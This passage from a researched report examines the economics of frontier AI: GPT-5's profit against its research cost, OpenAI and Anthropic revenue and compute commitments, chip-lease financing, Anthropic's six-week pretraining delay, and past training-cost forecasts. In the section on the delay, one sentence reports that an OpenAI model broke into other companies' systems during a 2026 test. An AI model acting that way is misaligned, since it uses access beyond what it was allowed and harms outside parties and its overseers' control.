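| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research and development | –$0.1 billion |

The gross margin is about 30 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 25 to 45 percent. After other operating costs, the margin is about –5 percent, with an interval of –30 to 10 percent. OpenAI also owed Microsoft around a fifth of its revenue, or $1.2 billion. Sevilla and colleagues left this out because it reflects how the two companies divide their profits more than the cost of running a model.

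Nearly half of the inference compute went to people who use ChatGPT for free. If the cost of that compute were counted as marketing, the gross margin for 2025 would be about 65 percent, close to what software companies usually earn. The operating result would stay the same, because the cost would only move to another line of the income statement.

By the same estimate, OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. To estimate GPT-5's share, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released o3 on April 16. OpenAI spent $5.3 billion on research and development in the sixteen weeks between then and GPT-5's launch. GPT-5's gross profit of nearly $2 billion covered about a third of this. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten to twelve months to cover the full amount, but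 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

Including GPT-5.2 does not change the result much. By February 2026, the two generations had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against more than $7 billion in research and development costs. Sevilla and colleagues thought three more months might be enough to break even, but at February's gross profit of $700 million a month, it would take more than four.

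The four-month window for research is the weakest part of the analysis, as its authors acknowledge. Some of the money spent in that window paid for work on later models, while GPT-5's ability to reason came partly from research done before April. The result also depends on counting research at all. GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which cost an estimated $400 million, so the gross profit probably covered the final run more than four times over. Amodei's argument therefore holds for GPT-5 only if a model's cost excludes the research that led to its final run. Since a company cannot do the final run without that research, the measure that includes both better tests whether the business works.

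### Revenue beside the compute bill

Revenue has grown so quickly since then that a judgment based on 2025 figures may already be out of date. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and Anthropic's grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July. Fortune (2026) wrote in February that Amodei had predicted revenue of as much as $70 billion by 2028. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was already $68 billion.

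You and Bye suggest that much of the recent jump came from coding agents, which became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue jumped in a similar way after ChatGPT appeared, growing more than tenfold to $1 billion a year in 2023, but it only tripled in 2024. Growth from people adopting an existing tool slows once most of them have it. A better model can open a new market, though nobody knows how many such markets are left. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would be as large as the world economy in about six years, so growth has to slow at some point, but this calculation gives little indication of when.

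Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from 144 percent in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when customers disliked several new Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Even so, growth of 47 percent a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year.

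The next table compares Anthropic's compute expense with its revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports compute's share of revenue for the last two quarters, and the operating results come from Rijo. The remaining shares and the first-quarter figures are calculated from the company's accounts.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute as a share of revenue | Operating result |
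|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 148% | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | 72% | –$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 58% | –$0.6 billion |

The rise from 48 to 58 percent, which worried some observers, came mostly from the price of short-term compute. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts. If the same capacity had cost a third less, the share would have stayed at 48 percent. Anthropic plans to replace these contracts with cheaper capacity in data centers that other companies run for it.

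The operating results matter more for Amodei's argument because they include the cost of research. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic lost $1.3 billion on revenue of $33 billion, or about 4 percent. A company whose compute bill grows fourfold a year can come that close to breaking even only if its revenue grows at a similar rate. In the formula above, this means r had risen nearly to the level of g.

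Profit forecasts are hard to judge because analysts and companies define profit differently. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted in July that Anthropic would earn over a billion dollars in the third quarter. The forecast was wrong by more than $1.5 billion if profit means operating profit under standard accounting rules. It was right on the company's own adjusted measure, which leaves out stock pay and donations and came to well over a billion dollars.

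OpenAI's spending is further ahead of its revenue than Anthropic's. The $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026, which doesn't include salaries, is more than its annualized revenue in August.

### Ordering compute before the customers arrive

Data centers take a year or more to build, so a developer has to order compute before it knows what it will earn. Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue orders compute for two years ahead and expects to spend half of that year's revenue on it. If it expects revenue to triple each year, to $90 billion, it orders $45 billion worth. If revenue only doubles each year, to $40 billion, it cannot pay the bill. If it plans for doubling instead, it orders $20 billion worth. If demand then triples each year, it can serve less than half of its potential customers, and the rest go to competitors.

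Amodei described this choice at the DealBook Summit in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of possible outcomes, so it expects actual growth to be higher about nine times in ten.

In early November 2026 Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and a week later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045. Google's cloud business accounts for about $121 billion.

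Of the total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. To keep compute at 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need $122 billion in revenue over those twelve months. Its revenue would have to grow about 25 percent a quarter, roughly half the third quarter's rate. The commitments average $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep compute at the same share, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its current level.

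Someone who thinks spending follows demand can point out that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2026, and that the company has over three years to triple it again. Rijo reports that by September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Anthropic also bought expensive short-term compute that summer, as a business does when demand exceeds its capacity. Its revenue is about two years ahead of its chief executive's forecast.

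*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) supports the opposite reading by contrasting Anthropic's fixed compute contracts with customers who can leave at any time. Some of the contracts may require payment even for capacity that Anthropic does not use. Past growth does not protect Anthropic, because a customer who spent nine times more this year can switch just as quickly to a better coding agent next year. A mild version of this risk occurred in the third quarter, when several weak releases coincided with a strong rival.

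Existing demand justifies most of what Anthropic owes in the next twelve months, and fairly modest growth would cover the rest. The case for what it owes from 2028 to 2030 depends on models it has not yet trained. OpenAI's plans depend on expected returns sooner and more heavily. It has projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, and in late 2025 Fortune put its infrastructure deals at more than $1 trillion.

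However, announced deals do not reliably predict what a company will spend. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, was supposed to grow from 1.2 gigawatts to more than 2. Palladium (2026) reports that the partners had secured financing for the expansion before operational and financial problems ended the plan.

### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the plan. Much of it was arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply, so those lenders were relying on future growth.

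The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google TPU systems with more than one gigawatt of capacity. A separate company created for the purpose borrows the money from investors, buys the chips as they are delivered and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. Broadcom, which profits from every chip that Google deploys, has agreed to cover part of any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion.

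| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior part, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom's promise is worth at most 2.75 percentage points of interest, the gap between the last two rows, because the senior lenders' right to be repaid first also contributes to that gap. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year.

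Five developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt for one site, Lake Mariner, still carries 7.75 percent interest, so lenders evidently see risks that Google's promise doesn't remove, such as construction delays.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. A later deal supports this: in October 2026, several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to fund another company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults.

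But the same deals also support the sceptics' case. Investors lent only 13 percent of the money for the first TPU deal without a supplier's promise behind it, and they charged much more interest on that part. The promises could also be weakest when lenders most need them, because the most likely reason for Anthropic to default is a collapse in demand for AI, which would also lower the resale value of the chips and hurt Broadcom's and Google's sales. Broadcom can probably absorb one such loss, but it has joined a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost around $1 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has estimated.

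Unlike Epoch AI, The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. It combines Huang's estimate with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030 and arrives at almost $7 trillion. The two conclusions are compatible because Epoch AI studied only Anthropic, which has exceptional growth and rich suppliers, while The Information looked at the whole industry, including smaller cloud companies that have neither. A shortage of capital would probably affect those companies long before it affected Anthropic.

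PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, gave a more sceptical assessment of Anthropic before the company published its accounts. It wrote that Anthropic had deployed $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment. It also warned that Amazon and Google were both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest business partners, so losing the support of either would hurt both its funding and its business.

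The prospectus weakened the first point. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Most of the capital that PitchBook counted as deployed was apparently unspent. The cash on hand would cover the company's commitments for about a year and a half even with no revenue. The second point stands, and the financing described above reinforces it, because Google now also guarantees rent on buildings that hold its own chips.

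Money may also stop being the limit because OpenAI and Anthropic run up against the world's supply of compute. They have been able to increase their compute faster than that supply has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects this to end within a few years, after which their compute growth will depend on how fast chipmakers and builders can expand.

### Rivals and automated research

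GPT-5's gross profit did not cover the cost of the research behind it, but OpenAI could still have been right to build it. Customers who would have left for Claude or Gemini stayed, and investors saw progress. A developer that skips a generation loses the revenue from one model and also has less money and fewer users when it trains the next. The decision to spend is therefore partly defensive, because each company has to compare what it would earn with a new model to what it would earn if only its rivals had one.

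Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by holding back, yet each gains by going ahead whatever the other does. The test for GPT-5 shows how this applies to training runs. A company that starts six weeks late while its rivals keep to their schedules loses six weeks of sales before the next rival model arrives. If all the companies start six weeks late, each model arrives later but sells for just as long.

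A company can also benefit from using its own model for research. Even without any sales, a new model that let OpenAI get 15 percent more out of its $15 billion research budget would be worth over $2 billion a year, as much as GPT-5's entire gross profit. It would also help OpenAI build a better successor. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, using models this way is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach what its safety policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger additional safety rules.

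Almost any training cost looks reasonable to someone who believes that the first company to automate research will gain a lasting lead, because the possible return is so large that the usual comparison of revenue and cost hardly matters. Of the arguments for spending more, this one has the least evidence, since no company has yet shown that such a lead would last.

### Anthropic's delayed run

The same prospect gives developers a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve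 its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, which postpones the internal benefit described above.

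Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a third of the 127 days GPT-5 was on sale, or about $600 million of its gross profit. The sum could be several times larger for Anthropic's next model, because the company's revenue is now much higher than OpenAI's was in 2025. However, Anthropic can use the chips reserved for the run to serve customers or for smaller experiments, which recovers part of the loss in a year when it was paying a premium for short-term compute. The delay may cost little if the model still comes out ahead of its rivals.

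Outsiders had doubted that Anthropic would act alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded to an earlier appeal by the company, saying he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. The delay is limited evidence against both views, because Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither possible nor desirable, and Anthropic has only postponed the run, not cancelled it or made it smaller.

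OpenAI has also stopped training for safety reasons, but in response to a breach. Altman said the company was forced to pause after one of its models broke into other companies' systems during a test in the summer of 2026. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that "ad hoc decisions to slow down" were not enough and that the industry needed a pace outsiders could predict and verify. Without one, a company that waits has to trust that its rivals will not use the time to overtake it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how long the American companies could delay, even jointly, without losing their lead.

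## Forecasts of runs costing $1 billion to $100 billion, and how they turned out

Several prominent forecasts put the cost of the largest training run at $1 billion to $10 billion by the end of 2026. The highest public estimate for a single final run is still about $490 million, for Grok 4 in 2025. But developers ordered clusters worth tens of billions of dollars roughly when some forecasters expected. Whether a forecast came true therefore depends largely on whether it was for the cost of a final run or of a cluster.

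This section compares the forecasts with three figures: Grok 4's $490 million for a final run, the $1 billion to $2 billion of computing suggested earlier for GPT-4.5's whole development, and the $34.5 billion of debt that pays for Anthropic's TPU systems, a cluster with more than a gigawatt of capacity. The research firm Bernstein priced a one-gigawatt AI data center at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion in October 2026, according to 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), so the TPU deal looks typical. A forecast of $10 billion is about twenty times too high for a final run but less than a third of the price of such a cluster.

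### Cotra's billion-dollar run in 2025

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she estimated how much compute such a system would need, then forecast hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. She assumed that the most expensive final training run in 2025 would use $1 billion of compute, in 2020 dollars. Renting the hardware for GPT-3 had cost about $4 million, so spending would have to triple every year for five years.

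Cotra expected spending to double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she estimated what a company would spend on a whole project, then took the share that would go to computing for the final run. The post argues that $1 billion was too high for 2025, and that her growth rate assumed companies would have an obvious incentive to build transformative AI, which would make it an upper limit instead of a central estimate. The post's author preferred $650 million, about halfway between $1 billion and Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million. In 2022, Cotra became slightly less confident in the billion-dollar run.

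Grok 4's $490 million is about $400 million in 2020 dollars, so Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5. Her compute forecast was much closer. She assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 and Grok 4, the two largest known runs of 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 cost less than she forecast because computing had become cheaper than she expected.

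### Lohn and Musser's impossible trend

OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what it would cost to continue that trend. They used the rental price of Google's TPU v3 and assumed that the chips ran at full advertised speed. On those assumptions, 10²⁰ FLOP cost about $520 and GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train. They thought $4.6 million was closer to the truth for GPT-3, but chose low prices to avoid exaggerating the problem.

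GPT-3 was already behind the trend when OpenAI released it. A run that kept up with the trend would have been more than five times as large. The table compares the costs Lohn and Musser calculated for later dates with cloud-price estimates for the most expensive known run completed by each date.

| Date | Cost if the trend had continued | Most expensive known run |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | $78 million (GPT-4) |
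| May 2023 | $13 billion | $78 million (GPT-4) |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | About $400 million (GPT-4.5) |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | $490 million (Grok 4) |

Cheaper computing would have made little difference. If each dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would have passed US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. Compute on the trend line grows more than elevenfold a year, while its price would fall by a factor of only 1.4.

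Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They correctly concluded that the trend would break "within two to three years at the latest" and might already have done so. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* used a slower doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year, which is far easier to afford.

They were less accurate about what would follow. They expected researchers to rely less on adding compute and more on better algorithms and specialized systems. Algorithms did improve quickly, but developers also kept building larger models. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is more than fourfold growth a year for five years. They had shown that a faster growth rate was unaffordable, which gave little indication of how much developers would spend at a slower one.

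### Amodei's statements in 2024

In April 2024, Dario Amodei told the podcast host Ezra Klein that the models then in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion" and that costs would move toward $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Cottier and colleagues summarize his forecast as "up to ten billion-dollar training runs in the next two years", a phrase that could also mean ten runs at a billion dollars each. In June 2024, Amodei suggested on the podcast *In Good Company* that models costing $10 billion or $100 billion might arrive in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

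He gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a more detailed forecast in November 2024. He guessed that most leading developers were working at a scale of about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. He expected a few billion in 2025 and possibly more than $10 billion in 2026. For 2027, he spoke of ambitions to build $100 billion clusters. His figures therefore seem to start with the cost of training a model and end with the price of the hardware. GPT-4's hardware was priced at $800 million, 20 times the training run's amortized cost of $40 million. At that ratio, a $100 billion cluster corresponds to a $5 billion run.

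GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained between May and September 2024, cost an estimated $400 million in rented computing. That is well short of the $1 billion Amodei gave in April but within the factor of three he allowed in November. If he meant the full cost of developing a model, $1 billion was about right for GPT-4.5. It was far too high for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model of 2024, which he later said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

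The forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026 missed by more. No final training run is known to have cost even a tenth of that. OpenAI's research and development spending in the sixteen weeks before GPT-5's release comes closer, at $5.3 billion, but that figure also covers the company's other projects.

Amodei knew Anthropic's plans and probably had a good idea of its rivals'. His forecasts partly described what developers intended to do, which makes their large error more surprising than an outsider's would be. He was also running a company that had to persuade investors to pay for larger runs.

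### Aschenbrenner's clusters

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the largest training clusters would grow tenfold every two years. He objected to measuring a model's cost by the rental price of a few months' computing, as people did when they said that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, because somebody has to build the whole cluster first.

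| Year | H100-equivalents | Price of the cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

His forecast for 2026 has held up well. The Microsoft data center in Atlanta that could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month in December 2025 had the computing power of about half a million H100s, assuming 40 percent utilization. That is about half the size he forecast. Bernstein's price for a gigawatt also falls within the tens of billions of dollars he forecast.

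Training runs have not grown to fill such clusters. *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (Duprey, 2026), an article about a post by Nvidia's chief executive, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 100,000 of these chips match roughly 225,000 H100s, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026. He was right about what companies would build, but his table was much too high if read as a forecast of training runs.

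### A billion dollars by the start of 2027

"The Rising Cost of Training Frontier AI Models" warns in its summary that "the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027" if the trend continues. The calculation behind this is short. It starts with GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million in March 2023 and applies the 2.4-fold annual growth that the study had measured. There are 3.8 years between then and the start of 2027:

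$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

The projected cost passes $1 billion in November 2026. The study's 90 percent interval for the growth rate is 2.0 to 2.9 times a year, which would put the cost at the start of 2027 between $560 million and $2.3 billion.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million to train, well above the $305 million that the same formula gives for that month. No later model has a higher public estimate, and even the low end of the forecast has since risen above Grok 4's estimated cost.

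GPT-6 Astra may have cost more than Grok 4. At the B200 rental prices reported in 2026, $3.68 to $9.52 an hour, a run on 100,000 chips would reach $1 billion in 44 to 113 days, a normal length for a final run. But the forecast concerns amortized cost, which grows more slowly. Assuming each installed chip cost $60,000, the cluster would lose about $1.9 billion in value in a year, so a run would take about six months to reach $1 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed how long training took or whether it used all the chips for the final run.

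Cottier and colleagues limited their forecast to publicly announced models, so a secret run would not count. With less than a month left, the forecast looks too high by about a factor of two, unless Astra's run was unusually long or used many more chips than the reported minimum.

### The forecasts compared

In the last three columns, each dollar figure is judged as a forecast of that column's kind of cost, even if the forecaster meant a different kind.

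| Forecast | What it counted | As a final run | As one model's development | As a cluster's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020: $1 billion in 2025 | Compute for the final run, in 2020 dollars | 2.5 times too high | About right | Too low |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022: 3.4-month doubling ends by about 2025 | Final run at rental prices | Right | – | – |
| Amodei, April 2024: near $1 billion in 2024 | Not defined | 2.5 times too high | About right | Too low |
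| Amodei, April 2024: $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Not defined | 10 to 20 times too high | Too high, except on the broadest measure | Too low |
| Amodei, November 2024: $100 billion by 2027 | Cluster | – | – | Undecided |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: tens of billions in 2026 | Cluster | At least 20 times too high | Too high | About right |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: $1 billion by the start of 2027 | Amortized final run | About 2 times too high | About right | Too low |

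Only the forecasts for final runs can be checked against independent estimates of the same kind of cost. The figures in the development column depend on an allowance for experiments that could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Even so, errors in the estimates alone can't easily explain why every dollar forecast was too high for a final run.

### Why runs fell short while clusters did not

Developers found cheaper ways to improve their models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. That is a fourfold drop each year, the rate Amodei later used in his essay on DeepSeek. When efficiency improves that fast, a developer can release a much better model every few months without a record-breaking training run. Kaplan disclosed that most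 of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, finds that she was close on spending and hardware prices but expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, when the actual rate was about 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes each FLOP 3.7 times as useful and the second makes it 243 times as useful.

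Cotra's estimate came mainly from a study of six image-recognition models. The compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not test their improvements directly on a system that did not yet exist. According to the review, most of the gains on the easy task of matching AlexNet had already been made, and the frontier had far more room for improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

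Reinforcement learning then made it much cheaper to improve a model through post-training than through more pretraining. These techniques appeared around September 2024, after Amodei's first statements and Aschenbrenner's essays. For a while, they kept final runs smaller, even at companies that could afford larger ones.

The money that might have paid for a $10 billion run went to experiments and to serving users. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research spending goes to final runs, as in earlier years, the company will spend $2.5 billion on all its final runs combined. It could spend $10 billion on one run, but that would take a fifth of its compute for the year away from customers and other research.

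Lohn and Musser's analysis did not account for this kind of demand, because it compared the cost of a model only with what governments had paid for large scientific projects and with US GDP. When a cluster also earns money from users, one model does not have to justify the cluster's whole cost. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in 2026, sooner than Amodei had expected. That revenue helped pay for clusters on the scale that Aschenbrenner had forecast.

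### Deutsche Bank's $900 billion

The largest recent figure, about $900 billion for hardware, comes from an October 2026 report on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human experts) by Deutsche Bank's research institute. According to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), the bank assumes that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take 10³⁰ FLOP. Completing the run in four months would require about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power.

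That figure is the price of the whole cluster. If the hardware depreciated at the rate assumed for GPT-4's, it would lose about $95 billion in value over a four-month run. Electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour would add $6 billion. The run would therefore cost around $100 billion, a ninth of the headline figure, and the hardware would keep most of its value.

The hardware price of $34.6 billion per gigawatt is plausible, though it is at the bottom of Bernstein's range. Vera Rubin, the most expensive design Bernstein examined, costs up to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, and at that price the cluster would cost just over $1 trillion. The assumed speed is more optimistic. Each chip would have to average 1.2 × 10¹⁶ useful FLOP per second, more than five times the peak speed of a B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. The bank must be assuming much shorter number formats, and a run that needed 16-bit numbers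 would take several times as many chips.

Nobody knows whether 10³⁰ FLOP is the right amount. Cotra considered several possible requirements, from estimates based on the human brain up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP for repeating all the computation that animals' brains performed over the course of evolution. A tenfold change in the requirement changes the bank's bill tenfold. Algorithms are also improving rapidly, so a model that needs 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods may need far less in 2030.

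Few companies would attempt such a run at 2026 prices. The $900 billion is more than the nearly $800 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expected to invest that year. The bank projects that by 2030 the hardware could cost $200 billion and a single run about $20 billion. The hardware projection requires prices to fall by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is close to the recent rate of improvement in chips. The projection for a run roughly matches the old trend of 2.4 times a year, which would take the cost from $1 billion at the start of 2027 to $20 billion in mid-2030.

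The compute is harder to reach on that schedule. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's. Fivefold annual growth from July 2025 would reach that size in spring 2030, but the largest known run has hardly grown since July 2025. 新浪网 reports that the bank also sees other obstacles, including waits of up to three years for some transformers and a possible shortage of good public text between 2026 and 2032. 张 notes in *生存还是毁灭？* that the bank does not predict superintelligence, and that its base case is AI that remains economically important without such a breakthrough.

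Older forecasts of very large runs depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, Epoch AI asked when one run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. If costs rise from Grok 4's at the 3.1-fold annual rate Epoch measured across all systems, a run would reach that sum around the end of 2030. At the 1.6-fold annual rate for the largest systems, that would happen in 2038.

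Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that training runs could start growing quickly again because developers had kept building data centers while their runs stayed small. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January 2027, and Vladimir Nesov guesses that the run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would cost $3.1 billion on H100s at the November 2026 rental price, or $1.7 billion on B200s at the lowest price reported that year. If he is right, the first run known to cost more than $1 billion will come only a few months after the date Cottier and colleagues forecast.

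## Training spending beside the Manhattan Project, Apollo and national output

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) per year. Grok 4's final training run, the most expensive with a public estimate, cost 0.0016 percent of 2025 GDP. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital expenditure of more than 2 percent of GDP in 2026. The comparison with the two public projects therefore depends heavily on whether AI spending is measured by a single training run or by these companies' capital expenditure.

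### What the three projects cost

The table also includes the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva. The figures for the two American projects come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The report's totals are in 2008 dollars, so the table's figures are 50% higher, roughly matching the rise in US prices since then.

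| Project | Money of the day | 2026 dollars | Peak year as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | $33 billion | 0.4% of US GDP |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | $150 billion | 0.4% of US GDP |
| LHC construction, to 2008 | 6.5 billion Swiss francs | About $8.5 billion | Below 0.01% of member states' GDP |

Converting past spending into today's dollars is less exact than the table suggests. Brookings, a Washington research institute, counts only $1.9 billion for the Manhattan Project up to the end of 1945, but its different price adjustment makes that about $43 billion today. For Apollo, The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion at the time, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars. This is higher than the table's figure partly because it includes ground facilities, salaries and overhead, but mostly because it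 uses NASA's price index for aerospace projects. At the general inflation rate used in the table, $25.8 billion would be about $200 billion.

A share of GDP avoids this problem because it compares spending with output in the same year. The Congressional Research Service dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but Brookings dates it to 1944, which fits the spending figures better. The Congressional Research Service's figures for the peak, 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of GDP, imply that the government was spending about 40 percent of GDP. That was true in 1944, but by 1946 the share had fallen to about a quarter.

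The LHC's cost also depends on what one counts. CERN's *Cost comparisons* gave 4.6 billion francs in 2010, or about $4 billion at the time, which is close to the 4.3 billion francs that CERN lists for materials alone. Staff costs bring the total to 6.5 billion, which still includes only CERN's share of the detectors. Over the almost fourteen years from approval to the first beam, that total averages just under 500 million francs a year, very roughly 0.003 percent of the combined output of CERN's member states. Even if spending peaked at three times the average, it would have stayed below 0.01 percent.

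### Three AI quantities

US GDP was $30.8 trillion in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, and reached an annual rate of $32.5 trillion by the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter, before adjusting for inflation. Output for all of 2026 should therefore be about $32.7 trillion.

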